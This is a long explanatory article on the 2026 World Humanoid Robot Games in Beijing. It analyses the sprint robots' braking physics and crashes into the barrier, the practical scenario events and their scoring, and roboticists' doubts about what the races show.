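Stopping takes about 2.2 seconds. The robot spends part of that time in the air, where it cannot brake, but its feet press correspondingly harder when they are on the ground, so the average braking force is the same as if they never left it.

| Speed | Example | Shortest stop | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 m/s | Average of the 2025 winner | 1.4 m | 0.6 s |
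| 10.5 m/s | Average of the 400-metre winner | 7.0 m | 1.3 s |
| 14 m/s | Slightly below Lightning's reported peak | 12.5 m | 1.8 s |
| 17 m/s | Tiangong Ultra's top speed | 18.4 m | 2.2 s |

The distance rises with the square of the speed, which is why stopping had been a much smaller problem in 2025.

Braking this hard also requires a very different posture from running. The braking force acts at the feet, well below the centre of mass, so it tends to pitch the robot onto its face. To prevent this, the robot has to plant its feet far enough ahead that the total force from the ground passes through its centre of mass. The line from the foot up to the centre of mass must lean back from the vertical by an average angle θ, where

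tan θ = μ

If μ is 0.8, θ is 39 degrees. If the centre of mass is one metre from the planted foot, the foot has to be, on average, about 62 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass.

At 17 metres per second the body catches up with the foot almost at once. In ordinary running the body can travel about a metre while one foot is down, passing over it on the way, but a braking foot has to leave the ground sooner. If the body travels only 40 centimetres during each contact and the robot takes six steps a second, the formula used earlier for the force of a running step gives an average upward push of seven times the robot's weight, compared with 2.8 times for running at the same speed.

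The robot must also get rid of its energy quickly. At the start of the stop, the braking force of 589 newtons removes energy at 10 kilowatts. In the simple model of the sprint, with a top speed of 17 metres per second, speeding the body up never takes more than 1.9 kilowatts. Motors can act as generators when they slow a joint, but the electronics and battery must then handle the current. Sliding soles and hard landings would absorb some of the energy, but they would reduce grip and balance. The stopping distance of 18 metres is therefore a best case, and a robot that managed only half the braking force would need 37 metres.

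### The space beyond the line

No report gives the exact length of the run-off. SBS News' *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, puts the mat several metres after the finish line, and Baptista calls the run-off short. The track in the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games rulebook had at most 10.43 metres of straight between the finish and the bend, which gives a rough upper limit. The 2026 layout was probably different, but a run-off of ten metres or less would fit both descriptions.

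A robot that crossed the line at 17 metres per second and braked perfectly would still hit a mat 10.43 metres away at 11.2 metres per second, faster than Usain Bolt's average speed in his record race. If the padding gave way by half a metre, the average force on the robot would be about 9,400 newtons, or 13 times its weight. Without braking, the force would be 29 times its weight. Human sprinters have at least 17 metres beyond the finish on a standard outdoor track.

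The robots would also have used up part of the run-off before they began braking. Chen Bin, who is in charge of the athletics events, told Beijing News that operators followed the robots with remote controls in 2025 but could no longer keep up. Referees therefore used an intercom to tell the operators to stop the robots remotely. At top speed, Tiangong Ultra covers 10.43 metres in 0.6 seconds, so it would probably reach the mat before a referee could speak and an operator could respond.

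*人型ロボット100メートル走を専門家が解説 なぜ最後は必ず「壁に激突」するのか* (2026), an explanatory article from the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online (人民網日本語版), attributes the crashes to a different delay. According to the article, the robot brakes only once its sensors detect the finish line, when the wall is already close. This is hard to reconcile with Han Gang's account of the navigation, because a robot that can locate itself on a map to within centimetres can also calculate its distance from the line in advance. The human stop command seems the more likely source of delay, though a robot could have used both the command and its sensors.

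### What the training rewarded

Teams had little reason to work on stopping, because timing ended at the line and the 2025 rules had no penalty for crashing afterwards. Gao Dawei, the engineer from team Tianxiao, told Xinhua's Wang Hongliu that the team had chosen a compromise to get the most performance out of the robot. Wang's article is about why the robots hit the wall, so the team presumably gave up some ability to stop, though Gao is not quoted saying so.

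Such a compromise could easily have arisen in training, though this is an inference, because X-Humanoid has not explained whether or how it rewarded its sprint policies for stopping. If each simulated run ended at 100 metres, a crash one step later would not reduce the policy's reward, so training would favour any gait that got the robot to the line sooner, even if the robot could not recover afterwards. If the simulation continued for a few more seconds, a fall after the line would lower the total reward, and training would discourage it.

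Even then, commanding the robot to stop might teach it very little. In the example reward used earlier, the speed score is e^(−(v − v*)²), where v* is the commanded speed. If v* drops straight from 17 metres per second to zero, the score is practically zero whether the robot is running at 17 or 10, so it gains almost nothing at first for slowing down. Engineers would have to lower the command gradually or reward deceleration directly. They would also have to train the robot to move from a forward-leaning sprint to the backward lean that braking requires.

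X-Humanoid's robots had evidently learned some braking. One of its developers told Hu Shujuan (2026), in *百米快过博尔特，难逃“翻车”名场面，机器人离满分还有多远？*, that in training the team could make the robots slow down and stay standing. The developer blamed the crashes mainly on the barrier being too close to the finish line, and added that it was there to protect spectators and that the team could replace broken parts. But Hu's article does not give the robots' speed before braking or the distance they needed to stop.

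### Guo's three remedies

Guo Yijie told Baptista that future versions could be lighter, brake harder and adopt a safer posture.

Cutting the robot's mass from 75 to 60 kilograms would reduce the energy and force of a crash by a fifth. It could also shorten the stopping distance if the motors, rather than the grip of the soles, limit braking, because the same motors could decelerate the lighter robot 25 per cent faster. This may well be the main benefit, since braking at the limit of grip takes so much power. If grip is the limit, a lighter body would not shorten the stop, because mass cancels out of the formula for distance.

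Harder braking would bring the robot's stopping distance closer to the 18.4-metre minimum, but the robot could not stop in less than that without better grip. If μ were 1 instead of 0.8, the shortest stop would be 14.7 metres, and the robot would have to lean back 45 degrees. Spikes would be the obvious way to gain grip, but referees at the Games did not allow them.

Guo did not explain what he meant by a safer posture. He may have meant a crouch, which lowers the centre of mass. That reduces the forward pitch proportionally, so the feet do not have to land as far ahead, and the robot has a shorter distance to fall. Or he may have meant a posture for hitting the mat. Landing on the whole trunk would put less bending load on the waist, which had broken during development, than landing head first.

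A fourth option is to start braking before the line. With 10.43 metres of run-off and perfect braking, Tiangong Ultra would have had to begin about 8 metres early, adding only 0.07 seconds to its time. Its reported lead over Lightning was 0.19 seconds, so it could still have won. But the added time rises quickly as the run-off gets shorter. With the mat five metres beyond the line, it would be about 0.25 seconds, enough to lose the race, and no team chasing a record had a reason to take that risk.

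### The venue or the robot?

The best evidence for X-Humanoid's explanation comes from the large-group 400 metres. China National Radio's *“冰丝带”竞速！人形机器人赛场见证中国硬核科技加速突围* (2026) reported that Tiangong Ultra braked sharply after winning that final and kept its balance without slipping. It averaged 10.5 metres per second in the race, so it was probably running at about that speed when it finished. TechRadar's *Robots have smashed human world records for the 100m sprint* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that researchers have stopped sprinting robots only in simulation.

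However, stopping from 17 metres per second requires shedding 2.6 times as much energy as stopping from 10.5. The 400-metre runner may also have used a different running program, since the team tuned the robot separately for each distance. Its stop shows that the robot's body can brake hard, but is only weak evidence that the sprint program could have done the same with more room. Global Times reported that Tiangong Ultra lost its balance before it reached the barrier in the opening heat, which gives some reason for doubt. The robot may have been trying to brake in too little space, or unable to stay upright once it stopped running at a steady speed.

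On any plausible estimate of its length, the run-off was too short for the fastest robots to stop before the barrier unless they slowed before the finish line. That is enough to explain the collisions, but it explains the damage less well. Human sprinters often run into padded walls at the end of indoor 60-metre races and usually walk away, though they arrive more slowly than Tiangong Ultra did and can use their arms and legs to soften the impact. A longer run-off would have spared the robots much of the damage, but X-Humanoid has yet to show in public that Tiangong Ultra can stop upright from its top speed.

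## How robots did at practical tasks at the Games

Unlike the sprints, the 21 scenario events required robots to handle objects, and often to find them first. These events began on 16 August, six days before the opening ceremony, and several took place in working buildings around Beijing.

The practical tasks came from nine settings, according to the Beijing Municipal Government. Liu Weiliang, a deputy head of the city's economy and information technology bureau, told Xinhua that the organisers surveyed people in fields such as commercial services and emergency rescue before designing the events. The tasks included bricklaying and garden management, according to Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, and sorting medicines, according to China Daily's *Robots rapidly adapt to real-world tasks* (2026).

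Results are much scarcer for the practical tasks than for the track events. Press reports usually describe the task and sometimes name a winner, but rarely give scores or mention failures. The table lists seven of the better-documented contests, only three of which have a reported result.

| Contest | Task | Time allowed | Teams | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | Tidy up, fold clothes, do laundry, take in a parcel | – | 38 | – |
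| Firefighting | Identify hazards, close valves, put out a fire | 30 min | 23 | 3 of the 12 teams that ran on 16 August finished |
| Hotel | Deliver luggage, restock a room, make the bed | 30 min | Over 10 | – |
| Library | Collect returns, shelve books, correct misplaced ones | 30 min | – | – |
| Vehicle charging | Handle the charging connectors of three vehicles | 30 min | – | – |
| Power-tool assembly | Drive screws with a robot hand | – | – | Winner drove 18 screws in 5 min |
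| Five-part contest | Run, carry, pass, grasp, get round obstacles | – | – | Winner took 7 min 38 s |

### Half the points for remote control

Unlike the sprinters, robots in the scenario events could be operated by remote control, but this halved their score. In People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026), Gong Xiao of the organising committee gave the weightings as 1.0 for full autonomy and 0.5 for remote control.

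The 2025 Games rulebook also favoured autonomous robots, but less strongly. It multiplied their scores in the scenario events by 1.5 and left the scores of remote-controlled robots unchanged. For the same work, a remote-controlled robot earned two-thirds as many points as an autonomous one in 2025, and half as many in 2026.

In scenario events, a weighting of 0.5 lets an autonomous robot that does slightly more than half of a job beat a remote-controlled robot that does all of it. The industry analyst Liu Dingding defended the principle to Global Times, saying that a robot loses its value if it still needs a person to operate it.

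One published figure on autonomy is misleading. *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (CP24, 2026), a Reuters story, cites Huawei, a technology partner of the Games, as saying that more than 40 per cent of the events required full autonomy. If all 30 competitive events except the two obstacle races required it, the share was 28 out of 51, or 55 per cent. Autonomy was optional in the scenario events, which made up 41 per cent of the total. *Intl robot games eye industrial adoption* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) also gave "more than 40 percent" as the share of scenario events in the June line-up, so someone may have confused the two shares.

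### Three rooms and a parcel

The household contest, new in 2026, began on 18 August in a smart apartment in Beijing. Tao (2026), in *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium*, reports that 38 teams competed for a maximum of 300 points. Tidying the living room was worth 75, folding clothes in the bedroom 100, and washing laundry in the bathroom and hanging it on the balcony 125.

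Two of the three rooms, and three-quarters of the points, therefore involved cloth. Six numbers can describe a rigid box's position and orientation, but a shirt can crumple in countless ways and changes shape with each touch, so the robot has to keep looking and adjusting its plan. The robot also has to carry laundry from the bathroom to the balcony, which gives it more chances to drop something.

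At some point a voice prompt told the robot that a parcel had arrived. The robot had to stop what it was doing, bring the parcel inside, and then resume. A robot that only follows a fixed list of actions cannot do this, because the task requires it to reach a safe stopping point, perhaps by putting down a half-folded shirt, keep a record of what it has finished, and find the shirt again when it returns. The three rooms already add up to 300 points, so the parcel apparently had no separate points, and Tao does not explain how judges scored it.

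Judges deducted points for collisions, dropped items and crossing boundaries. Tao doesn't give the amounts, but in 2025 the deductions were 3 points for dropping or damaging an object, 2 for knocking something over and 1 for leaving the permitted area. On that scale, a robot that dropped ten garments would lose 30 points, a tenth of the maximum.

If a person intervened even once, the judges treated the whole run as remote-controlled and halved its score. In 2025, a second command to an autonomous robot had led to a deduction of only 2 points.

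Under the new rule, a team could sometimes score higher by not helping a stuck robot. If a robot gets stuck with *a* points and could earn another *b* with help, its score is *a* without help and (*a* + *b*)/2 with it, so help raises the score only if *b* is greater than *a*. A robot that gets stuck after a perfect living room has 75 points, so help is worthwhile if it can then earn more than 75 of the remaining 225. After a perfect living room and bedroom, it has 175 points and only 125 remain, so its team does better not to help. A low score could therefore mean that one small problem had ended the run, even if the robot could have done much of the remaining work.

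Tao's report, published on the first day of the contest, gives no scores. Tao wrote that X-Humanoid entered Tianyi 2.0 in all the scenario events. The robot's body can rise from 130 to 165 centimetres, so it can reach both a towel rail and the bottom of a bedside cabinet, and it operates for more than two hours on a charge. It moves on wheels, so it does not have to balance on two feet. Its results are therefore very weak evidence of how well Tiangong Ultra runs, even though both robots use X-Humanoid's Huisi Kaiwu software platform.

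### Three finishers at the fire station

The firefighting contest is the only scenario event with a reported completion rate. It took place on 16 August at a working fire station. According to *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG* (Sun, 2026), each robot had 30 minutes to complete three tasks. It first had to find two randomly placed simulated hazardous substances and send the judges images identifying them. It then had to find and close three randomly chosen open valves of different types. Finally, it had to locate a real fire lit by firefighters, find an extinguisher and spray until the fire was out.

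Sun reports that three of the 12 teams that competed that Sunday finished, a completion rate of 25 per cent for the day. Sun also says that the contest put 23 teams through the exercise, but 23 must be the number entered. The other 11 either ran at another time or did not run, so it would be wrong to say that only three of 23 finished. If all 11 ran, the final total could be anywhere from three to 14.

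Even the three finishers may not have worked autonomously. Shortly before their robots' runs, some team members were wearing virtual-reality headsets and adjusting the robots remotely. Such headsets also let an operator see through a robot's cameras and guide it. Sun does not specify whether the finishers were autonomous or remotely controlled.

A team from UniX AI, a Chinese robot maker, completed its run within the time limit. Its robot worked more slowly than human firefighters, and its hand needed two attempts to line up with its target while operating the extinguisher. The team had prepared for this, and its representative, Yang Liqi, said the robot could make up to three attempts, stopping once it detected white smoke.

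Simple arithmetic shows why retries matter so much in a long job. The firefighting contest can be divided into eight steps: identifying two substances, closing three valves, locating the fire, finding the extinguisher and putting out the fire. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, the chance of completing them all is

P = p⁸

A completion rate of 25 per cent corresponds to a p of about 0.84, so a robot could succeed at each step five times out of six and still fail most of its runs. If it could detect each failure and try once more, its chance of success at each step would rise to 1 − 0.16², or about 97 per cent, and it would complete about 81 per cent of runs. This assumes that the robot has time for a second try and that a first failure does not make a second more likely. The second assumption could fail if, for example, rain on a camera lens spoiled both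 attempts.

Rain affected the contest, and changes in the light made it harder for robots to recognise objects. Yang said this was one reason some teams could not complete their runs that morning. Gao Naixiang, a Unitree engineer quoted in Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026), said the common failures across the scenario events were interrupted movements, errors in recognising a target and failed grasps.

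The Tiangong team completed only one of the three firefighting tasks. Its robot was probably Tianyi 2.0, since X-Humanoid had entered that model in all the scenario events. Jin Chenran, the team's representative, told Sun that such failures provide data for improving algorithms, such as why a robot failed to recognise an object or chose the wrong path. X-Humanoid made the fastest sprinter but had no comparable lead here, though one run in the rain is too little evidence to judge Tianyi 2.0.

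### Hotel rooms, microwaves and car chargers

The hotel contest also began on 16 August, at the Beijing Continental Grand Hotel. Each robot had 30 minutes to take luggage to an assigned room, restock towels, slippers and bottled water, remove the dirty linen and make the bed. More than ten teams took part, according to Xinhua.

Li Ziye, who ran the event, said judges also marked neatness, so finishing in time was not enough for a high score. The difficulties included soft items that change shape, a loaded trolley that is hard to balance and a series of tasks long enough to expose any instability. Zhang Yizhuo, from a joint team of Renmin University and X-Humanoid, said narrow corridors made the luggage hard to manoeuvre. Even a wheeled robot that steers well on its own has to allow for the length and swing of what it is pushing.

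The library contest required less strength but more reading. Robots had 30 minutes in a working library to collect returned books, shelve them and reshelve misplaced ones. To spot a misplaced book, a robot has to read its label and work out where it belongs, even when nothing looks out of place.

The restaurant contest took place in a makeshift restaurant. A robot had to pick up a snack with tongs, put it in a microwave and turn the dial to five minutes. It lost points if the setting was off by more than a minute, and it could also lose points for spilling too much of a drink during delivery. A one-minute tolerance is generous for a kitchen, but turning a dial is harder for a robot than for a person because its fingers may slip without the robot detecting it.

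Accounts of the vehicle-charging task differ slightly. People's Daily reports that robots had 30 minutes either to charge three vehicles in succession or to disconnect the charging connectors and put them back. The Beijing Municipal Government describes a single task covering all three vehicles, from unplugging the connectors to returning them. Either way, a robot had an average of ten minutes per vehicle for work that takes a driver perhaps a minute.

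The city government presents this contest as evidence of "increasingly practical capabilities", but it describes only what the robots were required to do, not how many succeeded. In an office contest, it says, "many robots" could arrange nameplates, print documents and shred paper autonomously. It does not give the number of entrants, so "many" could mean most of them or a small minority.

### Beans, screws and flexible cables

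The eight events for robot hands included picking up beans with tweezers, weighing powder, prying off bottle caps, assembling parts with power tools and connecting flexible cables. CP24 describes the cable event as a test of vision, mechanical alignment and force control.

A flexible cable is difficult to plug in because gripping it does not fully determine where its end is. If a robot holds a cable 5 centimetres behind the plug and the cable bends by 3 degrees in between, the tip will be about 2.6 millimetres out of place (50 × sin 3°), enough to miss many small sockets. The robot therefore has to track the plug as well as its own hand. It also has to push hard enough to seat the plug without buckling the cable. If the plug catches on the rim of the socket, the robot has to detect the resistance and change the angle, since pushing harder could damage both parts.

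OmniHand, a robot hand from the Shanghai company AgiBot, won seven of the eight gold medals, according to People's Daily. It has 16 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. The Beijing company LinkerBot won the eighth gold, for power-tool assembly, with a hand of its own design. If both reports are right, an OmniHand must have won the cable event, though neither its time nor the number of cables it connected is known.

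LinkerBot's winning robot installed 18 screws in five minutes without human intervention, an average of one every 17 seconds. This is the most useful result from the hand events because it includes the amount of work, the time taken and the level of autonomy. However, it doesn't show how many attempts failed or whether the screws were tight enough. A factory would also need to know whether the robot could keep up that rate for a whole shift.

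AgiBot had a conflict of interest because its subsidiary AGILINK, which makes the OmniHand, was the officially certified supplier of dexterous-hand equipment for the Games, according to humanoid.guide's *World Humanoid Robot Games adds Robot Home in Beijing*. This does not mean that the judges favoured AgiBot, but if several teams used the official supplier's hand, the seven golds may partly reflect how many OmniHands took part. AGILINK also told Global Times that a win would show that a product had passed a "demonstration-grade" threshold for practical use. humanoid.guide says that Global Times did not describe the measurement criteria in detail, and treats this as a supplier's claim, not a published standard.

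### Running, carrying and fetching

The five-part contest, which mixed running with handling objects, came closest to combining Tiangong Ultra's speed with useful work. It was a competitive event, not one of the 21 scenario events. Team Tianjiao won it in 7 minutes 38 seconds with a fully autonomous Tiangong Ultra.

This time comes from an article by Zhang that quotes UBTech, an X-Humanoid shareholder, and uses the company's pictures and video, so it should be treated as UBTech's figure. Zhang reports that the team won by a huge margin but does not give the other teams' times, the length of the run or the weight of the load.

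Without those details, 7 minutes 38 seconds is hard to interpret. Running probably took up only a small part of it. Even a 400-metre run would have taken Tiangong Ultra only about 38 seconds at the pace of its 400 metres win, leaving seven minutes for everything else, so a high top speed would have helped very little. If Zhang's account is accurate, the win shows that Tiangong Ultra can do some handling work and that its body is not suited only to racing. One contest on a prepared course is not enough to support Zhang's conclusion that the win proved the robot's ability to work in complex real environments.

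### How much had changed since 2025?

The hotel cleaning contest is the best baseline from the 2025 Games because its rules are public and two news outlets agree on the winner. UniX AI's robot tidied a staged hotel room in under nine minutes, according to Quartz's *China’s robot Olympics just ended*. Yicai Global's *Unitree, Beijing Android Center Shine at First 'Robot Olympics'* also names UniX AI as the winner and reports that Tianyi 2.0 took silver and bronze in materials handling.

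The World Humanoid Robot Games rulebook describes a limited cleaning task. A robot had 20 minutes to open a door, put nine pieces of rubbish into a bin, leave and close the door. The rubbish lay in plain view on three pieces of furniture in a five-by-five-metre room, which teams could map beforehand. A plastic bag or a crushed water bottle was worth 12 points, an uncrushed bottle 9 and a ball of paper 6, which suggests that the organisers expected the bag and the crushed bottle to be the most difficult of these. Neither news report specifies whether the winner cleared all nine pieces or worked autonomously.

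Other events in 2025 were also simplified. In the luggage contest, robots moved empty suitcases to hotel rooms represented by door stickers on a wall. In the materials-handling final, a robot had 15 minutes to move two boxes weighing about 5 kilograms each. In 2026, robots took luggage through the corridors of a real hotel, and the factory assembly event copied procedures from an engine cylinder-head production line.

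The tasks became much harder, so results from the two years cannot be compared directly. A robot that failed to make a bed within 30 minutes in 2026 could still be far more capable than one that took nine minutes to clear rubbish in 2025. The 100 metres was the same distance in both years, so its improvement is easy to measure. The harder tasks show that organisers expected more of the robots, but they don't show whether the robots improved. A better test would be to repeat the 2025 cleaning contest with the same room and rubbish, and compare both the times and the share of robots that finished.

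Winners' results are also weak evidence of how a typical robot performs. If each of the 38 household robots had a 10 per cent chance of a faultless run, the chance that at least one would manage it would be 98 per cent (1 − 0.9³⁸). A video of that run would look impressive, but a customer who bought the same robot could expect it to make mistakes nine times out of ten. The 2025 rules further favoured good runs by letting each team make up to two attempts at a scenario event and choose which one counted.

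Liu Weiliang's claim to Xinhua that performance at the Games "provides evidence of commercial viability" is therefore too strong. A successful run shows that a robot can do the job under those conditions, but a business also needs to know how often it will fail, what each failure will cost and how much supervision it needs. Zhao Weidong, deputy director of the organising committee's office, was more cautious, telling Sun that many simulations of real work "may still be at an early stage".

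Official accounts published after the Games focused on winners and completed tasks. The state-run newspaper Global Times did report the firefighting completion rate, so Chinese media did not hide failures entirely. But one completion rate from a rainy day is not enough to judge all 21 events. The firefighting robots may have done worse than the others because they worked outdoors, or robots in the other events may have done just as badly without anyone reporting it.

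According to People's Daily, the organisers released a public dataset at the closing ceremony with more than 2,500 hours of robot operation from training, preparation and the contests. If it includes failed runs and labels them clearly, it may provide better evidence, because outside researchers could use it to calculate failure rates for each task.

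## Why many roboticists were not impressed

The roboticists who played down the sprint accepted that the robot was fast, but they doubted that a fast run shows much about how well a robot could do the housework, factory shifts or rescue work people want it for.

Some of the most widely repeated criticism is older than the race. Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, were talking about the half-marathon that Honor's Lightning won in April 2026. Their comments originally appeared in Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026). In August, The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* repeated their comments under a headline about unimpressed roboticists. It noted that Brooks had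 meant an earlier race, but it gave no date for Ding's remark or for similar ones by Alan Fern of Oregon State University, also quoted in the April article.

Fern later commented on the sprint, as did Michael Milford, who directs the robotics centre at Queensland University of Technology. Both spoke to the New York Times after the 9.39-second heat, for Zhuang's *A Chinese Robot Beat Usain Bolt's 100-Meter Record. Should We Be Impressed?* Fern's colleague Jonathan Hurst, who co-founded the robot maker Agility Robotics, spoke to AP about the Games.

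### A track that the robot already knows

A sprinting robot needs to work out very little about its surroundings. X-Humanoid had mapped the venue in advance, the lane was flat and empty, and the only goal was to reach the other end. Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University points out in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that the finish line does not suddenly change shape. Milford described the robots as capable in "very specific and somewhat contrived events" and said that most of the sports do not translate directly into usefulness around the house.

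AP attributes the point about predictable tracks to experts in general. In the remark it quotes, Hurst instead looks for progress in warehouses and factories where humanoids "do work autonomously for hours" and create economic value. This measure suits his company, Agility, which makes a warehouse humanoid called Digit. It is still reasonable, since a factory manager would probably choose something similar.

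The robots had rehearsed the half-marathon route, though it was a varied one. It had more than ten types of terrain, slopes of up to 8 per cent and 22 turns, and Zhao Mingguo of Tsinghua University called autonomous navigation of such a course a major test of agility, according to Antara News. Fern accepted that the robots were autonomous "for that particular task" and compared them with the first autonomous cars, which could only follow a lane. He would have found it more interesting to see whether a robot could get through a crowded market in a brand-new place without hitting anyone.

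Most of the half-marathon field did not have even this limited autonomy. Scientific American reports that only 38 per cent of the entries ran autonomously and that people steered the rest remotely. The figure dates from the registration stage. CCTV News' *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026), published almost four weeks before the race, gives it as the share of teams using autonomous navigation. Slashdot's *Robots Beat Human Records At Beijing Half-Marathon* gives a similar race-day figure of about 40 per cent of robots. The Next Web cited the 38 per cent when criticising the sprint, but it does not apply there because every robot in the 100 metres had to be autonomous.

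The 400-metre obstacle race gives some idea of how much a flat lane helps. Team Tianjiao won it in 4 minutes 11.44 seconds, Zhang and Chen reported, apparently with Tiangong Omni. That is five and a half times as long as Omni took over a flat 400 metres. Any runner would slow down for 16 obstacles, including a tunnel, so the robot's limitations explain only part of the difference. On the other hand, people were steering all the robots in that final, and they were still slow. Guo Yijie of X-Humanoid said the hardest part was controlling the whole body in response to the surroundings. (The time itself may be wrong. Another Global Times report gives exactly the same one for Team Tiangong's relay, and two events are unlikely to have matched to the hundredth of a second.)

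Guo's answer to this kind of criticism is that running develops general mobility, which helps a robot cope with different terrain. He told Baptista that Omni had climbed from the first floor of X-Humanoid's headquarters to the seventeenth in an internal test. Stairs differ from a running track, but they are also regular, with one flight much like the next. Baptista does not report whether Omni had practised on them, whether anyone was steering it or how many attempts it needed. The climb also does not show that running made it possible. X-Humanoid could test that by training two copies of the same robot, only one of them to run, and comparing them on terrain new to both.

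### The robot that played tennis

Zhuang reports that Fern was more impressed by a tennis robot that returned balls to a human opponent. Robots played both tennis and table tennis against people on 22 August, so the two events are easy to confuse. Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) describes a singles tennis match between a former champion and a humanoid from the Chinese company Galbot. In the table-tennis showcase, AgiBot's Expedition A3 rallied with the Olympic gold medallist Ding Ning, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026).

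His reason was that the robot had to deal with something unpredictable. A sprinter can repeat nearly the same stride for most of the race. A tennis player has to track a fast ball, decide where to go, get there and time the stroke, then do it again with a different ball. Zheng Jie hit slices and made the robot move from side to side and from front to back. It lost its balance on a high, looping ball and landed flat on its back, but it got up within seconds and continued. None of the sprinters had to recover from a mistake like this and carry on.

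The match was a showcase, however, and Global Times gives no score. It says Zheng raised the difficulty partway through, which suggests the earlier shots were gentle. It also says the robot's serves passed 100 kilometres per hour, leaving the robot only fractions of a second to react. This is confused, since a server does not have to react to its own serve. The article does not give the speed of the balls Zheng hit.

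It also doesn't explain how the tennis robot saw the ball. Robots in the table-tennis competition relied on ten motion-capture cameras around the table, which gave them much better information than their own cameras would have. *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG* (Zhang, 2026) reports that one finalist, from the University of Hong Kong, had originally designed its system to use the robot's own cameras. If the tennis robot also had outside help, its achievement was mainly in predicting and moving, and less in seeing.

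Table tennis was in one way a better test of intelligence than the sprint, because all 12 teams used the same model of humanoid, so differences in the results came mostly from software. An organiser, Tang Minqin, estimated that a robot might have only 0.3 seconds to see the ball, predict its path, choose a stroke and swing. Ping Luo, who leads the Hong Kong team, argued that the table is a work surface, and that similar skills could help with sorting or cleaning, where objects usually move much more slowly. These skills apply more directly to useful work than running does, though table tennis doesn't test whether a robot can handle objects that crumple, such as shirts.

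### A large improvement without a breakthrough

Fern, who helped build Cassie, the robot that ran 100 metres in 24.73 seconds in 2022, called the improvement to 9.39 seconds an "enormous achievement". But he also said that gains in robot sports come mostly from better hardware and refined controls, with no significant technological breakthrough.

He had said much the same about the half-marathon. He told Scientific American that the basic principles of robot walking were not new, and that what had changed since 2025 was "good old-fashioned engineering and investment". This year's robots were faster and held together, while many of the 2025 robots had broken.

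Hurst, who created Cassie with Fern, dates the real advance to 2021, when the robot ran 5 kilometres outdoors. He believes Cassie was the first two-legged robot to control its own running gait outdoors using reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that X-Humanoid also uses. He says perhaps six people in the field realised what this meant. Five years later, teams around the world were reproducing the approach at a fraction of the cost. Fern and Hurst have some interest in this account because it credits their own robot.

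A forecast from a rival company supports them, though. In October 2025, when the best time at the Games was still 21.50 seconds, Wang Chuang of AgiBot told Peng that robots would run faster than Bolt at the next Games. He reasoned that progress can be rapid once manufacturers optimise a robot for one activity. It would have been hard to predict this ten months ahead if the improvement had depended on a discovery that nobody had made. One correct forecast could be luck, and X-Humanoid has not published enough about its methods for outsiders to rule out something new. But even Xinhua's *What 9.39 seconds says about human ingenuity* (2026), which defends the race, says that progress on this scale "rarely comes from a single breakthrough" and credits work on the joints, structure, control algorithms and navigation.

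The disagreement is therefore about how much to value engineering. Dennis Hong, who teaches engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the 8.86-second semi-final "a significant milestone" because balance, control, impacts, actuator performance and robustness all become much more challenging as a two-legged robot runs faster (*A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record*, AP report carried by WGAU, 2026).

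Peng also cites several unnamed industry experts who argue for racing because it tests the motors' power and endurance, the cooling and the balance software all at once. Testing them together is useful because a change that helps one part can harm another. A stronger motor, for example, may produce more heat and add weight to the leg.

Ding said motors could already handle short runs and cooling was the bottleneck over a half-marathon, so a 100-metre race mainly tests peak force and balance. In April, Ding concluded that hardware was no longer the limit. That may be true at half-marathon pace, but X-Humanoid later won the sprint with stronger joints and a lighter body, and Guo expects hardware to become a major constraint at around eight seconds.

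### Is folding laundry harder than running?

According to Ding, people have "a cognitive bias" that makes them think beating the human half-marathon record is harder than folding laundry, "which is not true". People judge a task by how hard they would find it themselves, and far more people can fold a towel than run at a record pace.

Brooks said that when a person runs a half-marathon, others can reasonably infer that the runner has good balance and perception and could do many other things. They can't infer this about a robot, because engineers may have built and trained it for that one activity. Brooks has warned for nearly a decade against confusing performance with competence in this way.

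Roboticists call a version of this idea Moravec's paradox. In 1988 Hans Moravec wrote that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perception and mobility. His inclusion of mobility is slightly awkward for today's sceptics. If legged robots have gone from struggling to walk to outrunning people, robot hands could improve just as much. Ding's comparison describes the technology in 2026 and won't necessarily hold later.

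Besides handling a material that keeps changing shape, a robot doing laundry may have to deal with a shirt that is inside out, with one sleeve under another garment, Fung notes. A person shakes it out, feels the fabric slip and adjusts their grip almost without thinking, but a robot needs a way to do each of these. Fung wrote in October 2026 that no robot could yet reliably do the whole job, from carrying the basket to the washing machine through to ironing. Robots at the Games also had trouble picking up beans and opening jars (Gil, *The Robots Beat Usain Bolt, Then Met Their Match*, 2026) and hammering nails (Nature, *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress*, 2026).

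However, the comparison uses a stricter standard for laundry than for running. Tiangong Ultra needed one good run, on a prepared track with its engineers nearby. Robots can fold laundry by that standard too, and Fung links to a demonstration by the American company Figure. They cannot yet fold whatever comes out of the basket, day after day, in an unfamiliar house, but they cannot yet run reliably through an unfamiliar town either. The difference between prepared and open-ended tasks therefore explains at least part of what Ding attributes to the difference between running and folding.

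Fung notes that a fixed robot arm can reach forward without any risk of falling, but a humanoid may have to move its hips, legs and feet to stay stable while it reaches across a table. Better balance could therefore help a humanoid reach for laundry, but it would not help the robot find a sleeve.

### What a race shows about safety

Brooks made the harshest criticism. He called the half-marathon "a stupid publicity stunt" and compared it to the old races between horses and cars. He said nobody could use anything from it in an application "because it shows no safety at all". The robots ran a known course and did not interact with people. He also asked how many support staff and vehicles had followed them. Lightning hit a barricade, fell and stayed down until its handlers stood it up.

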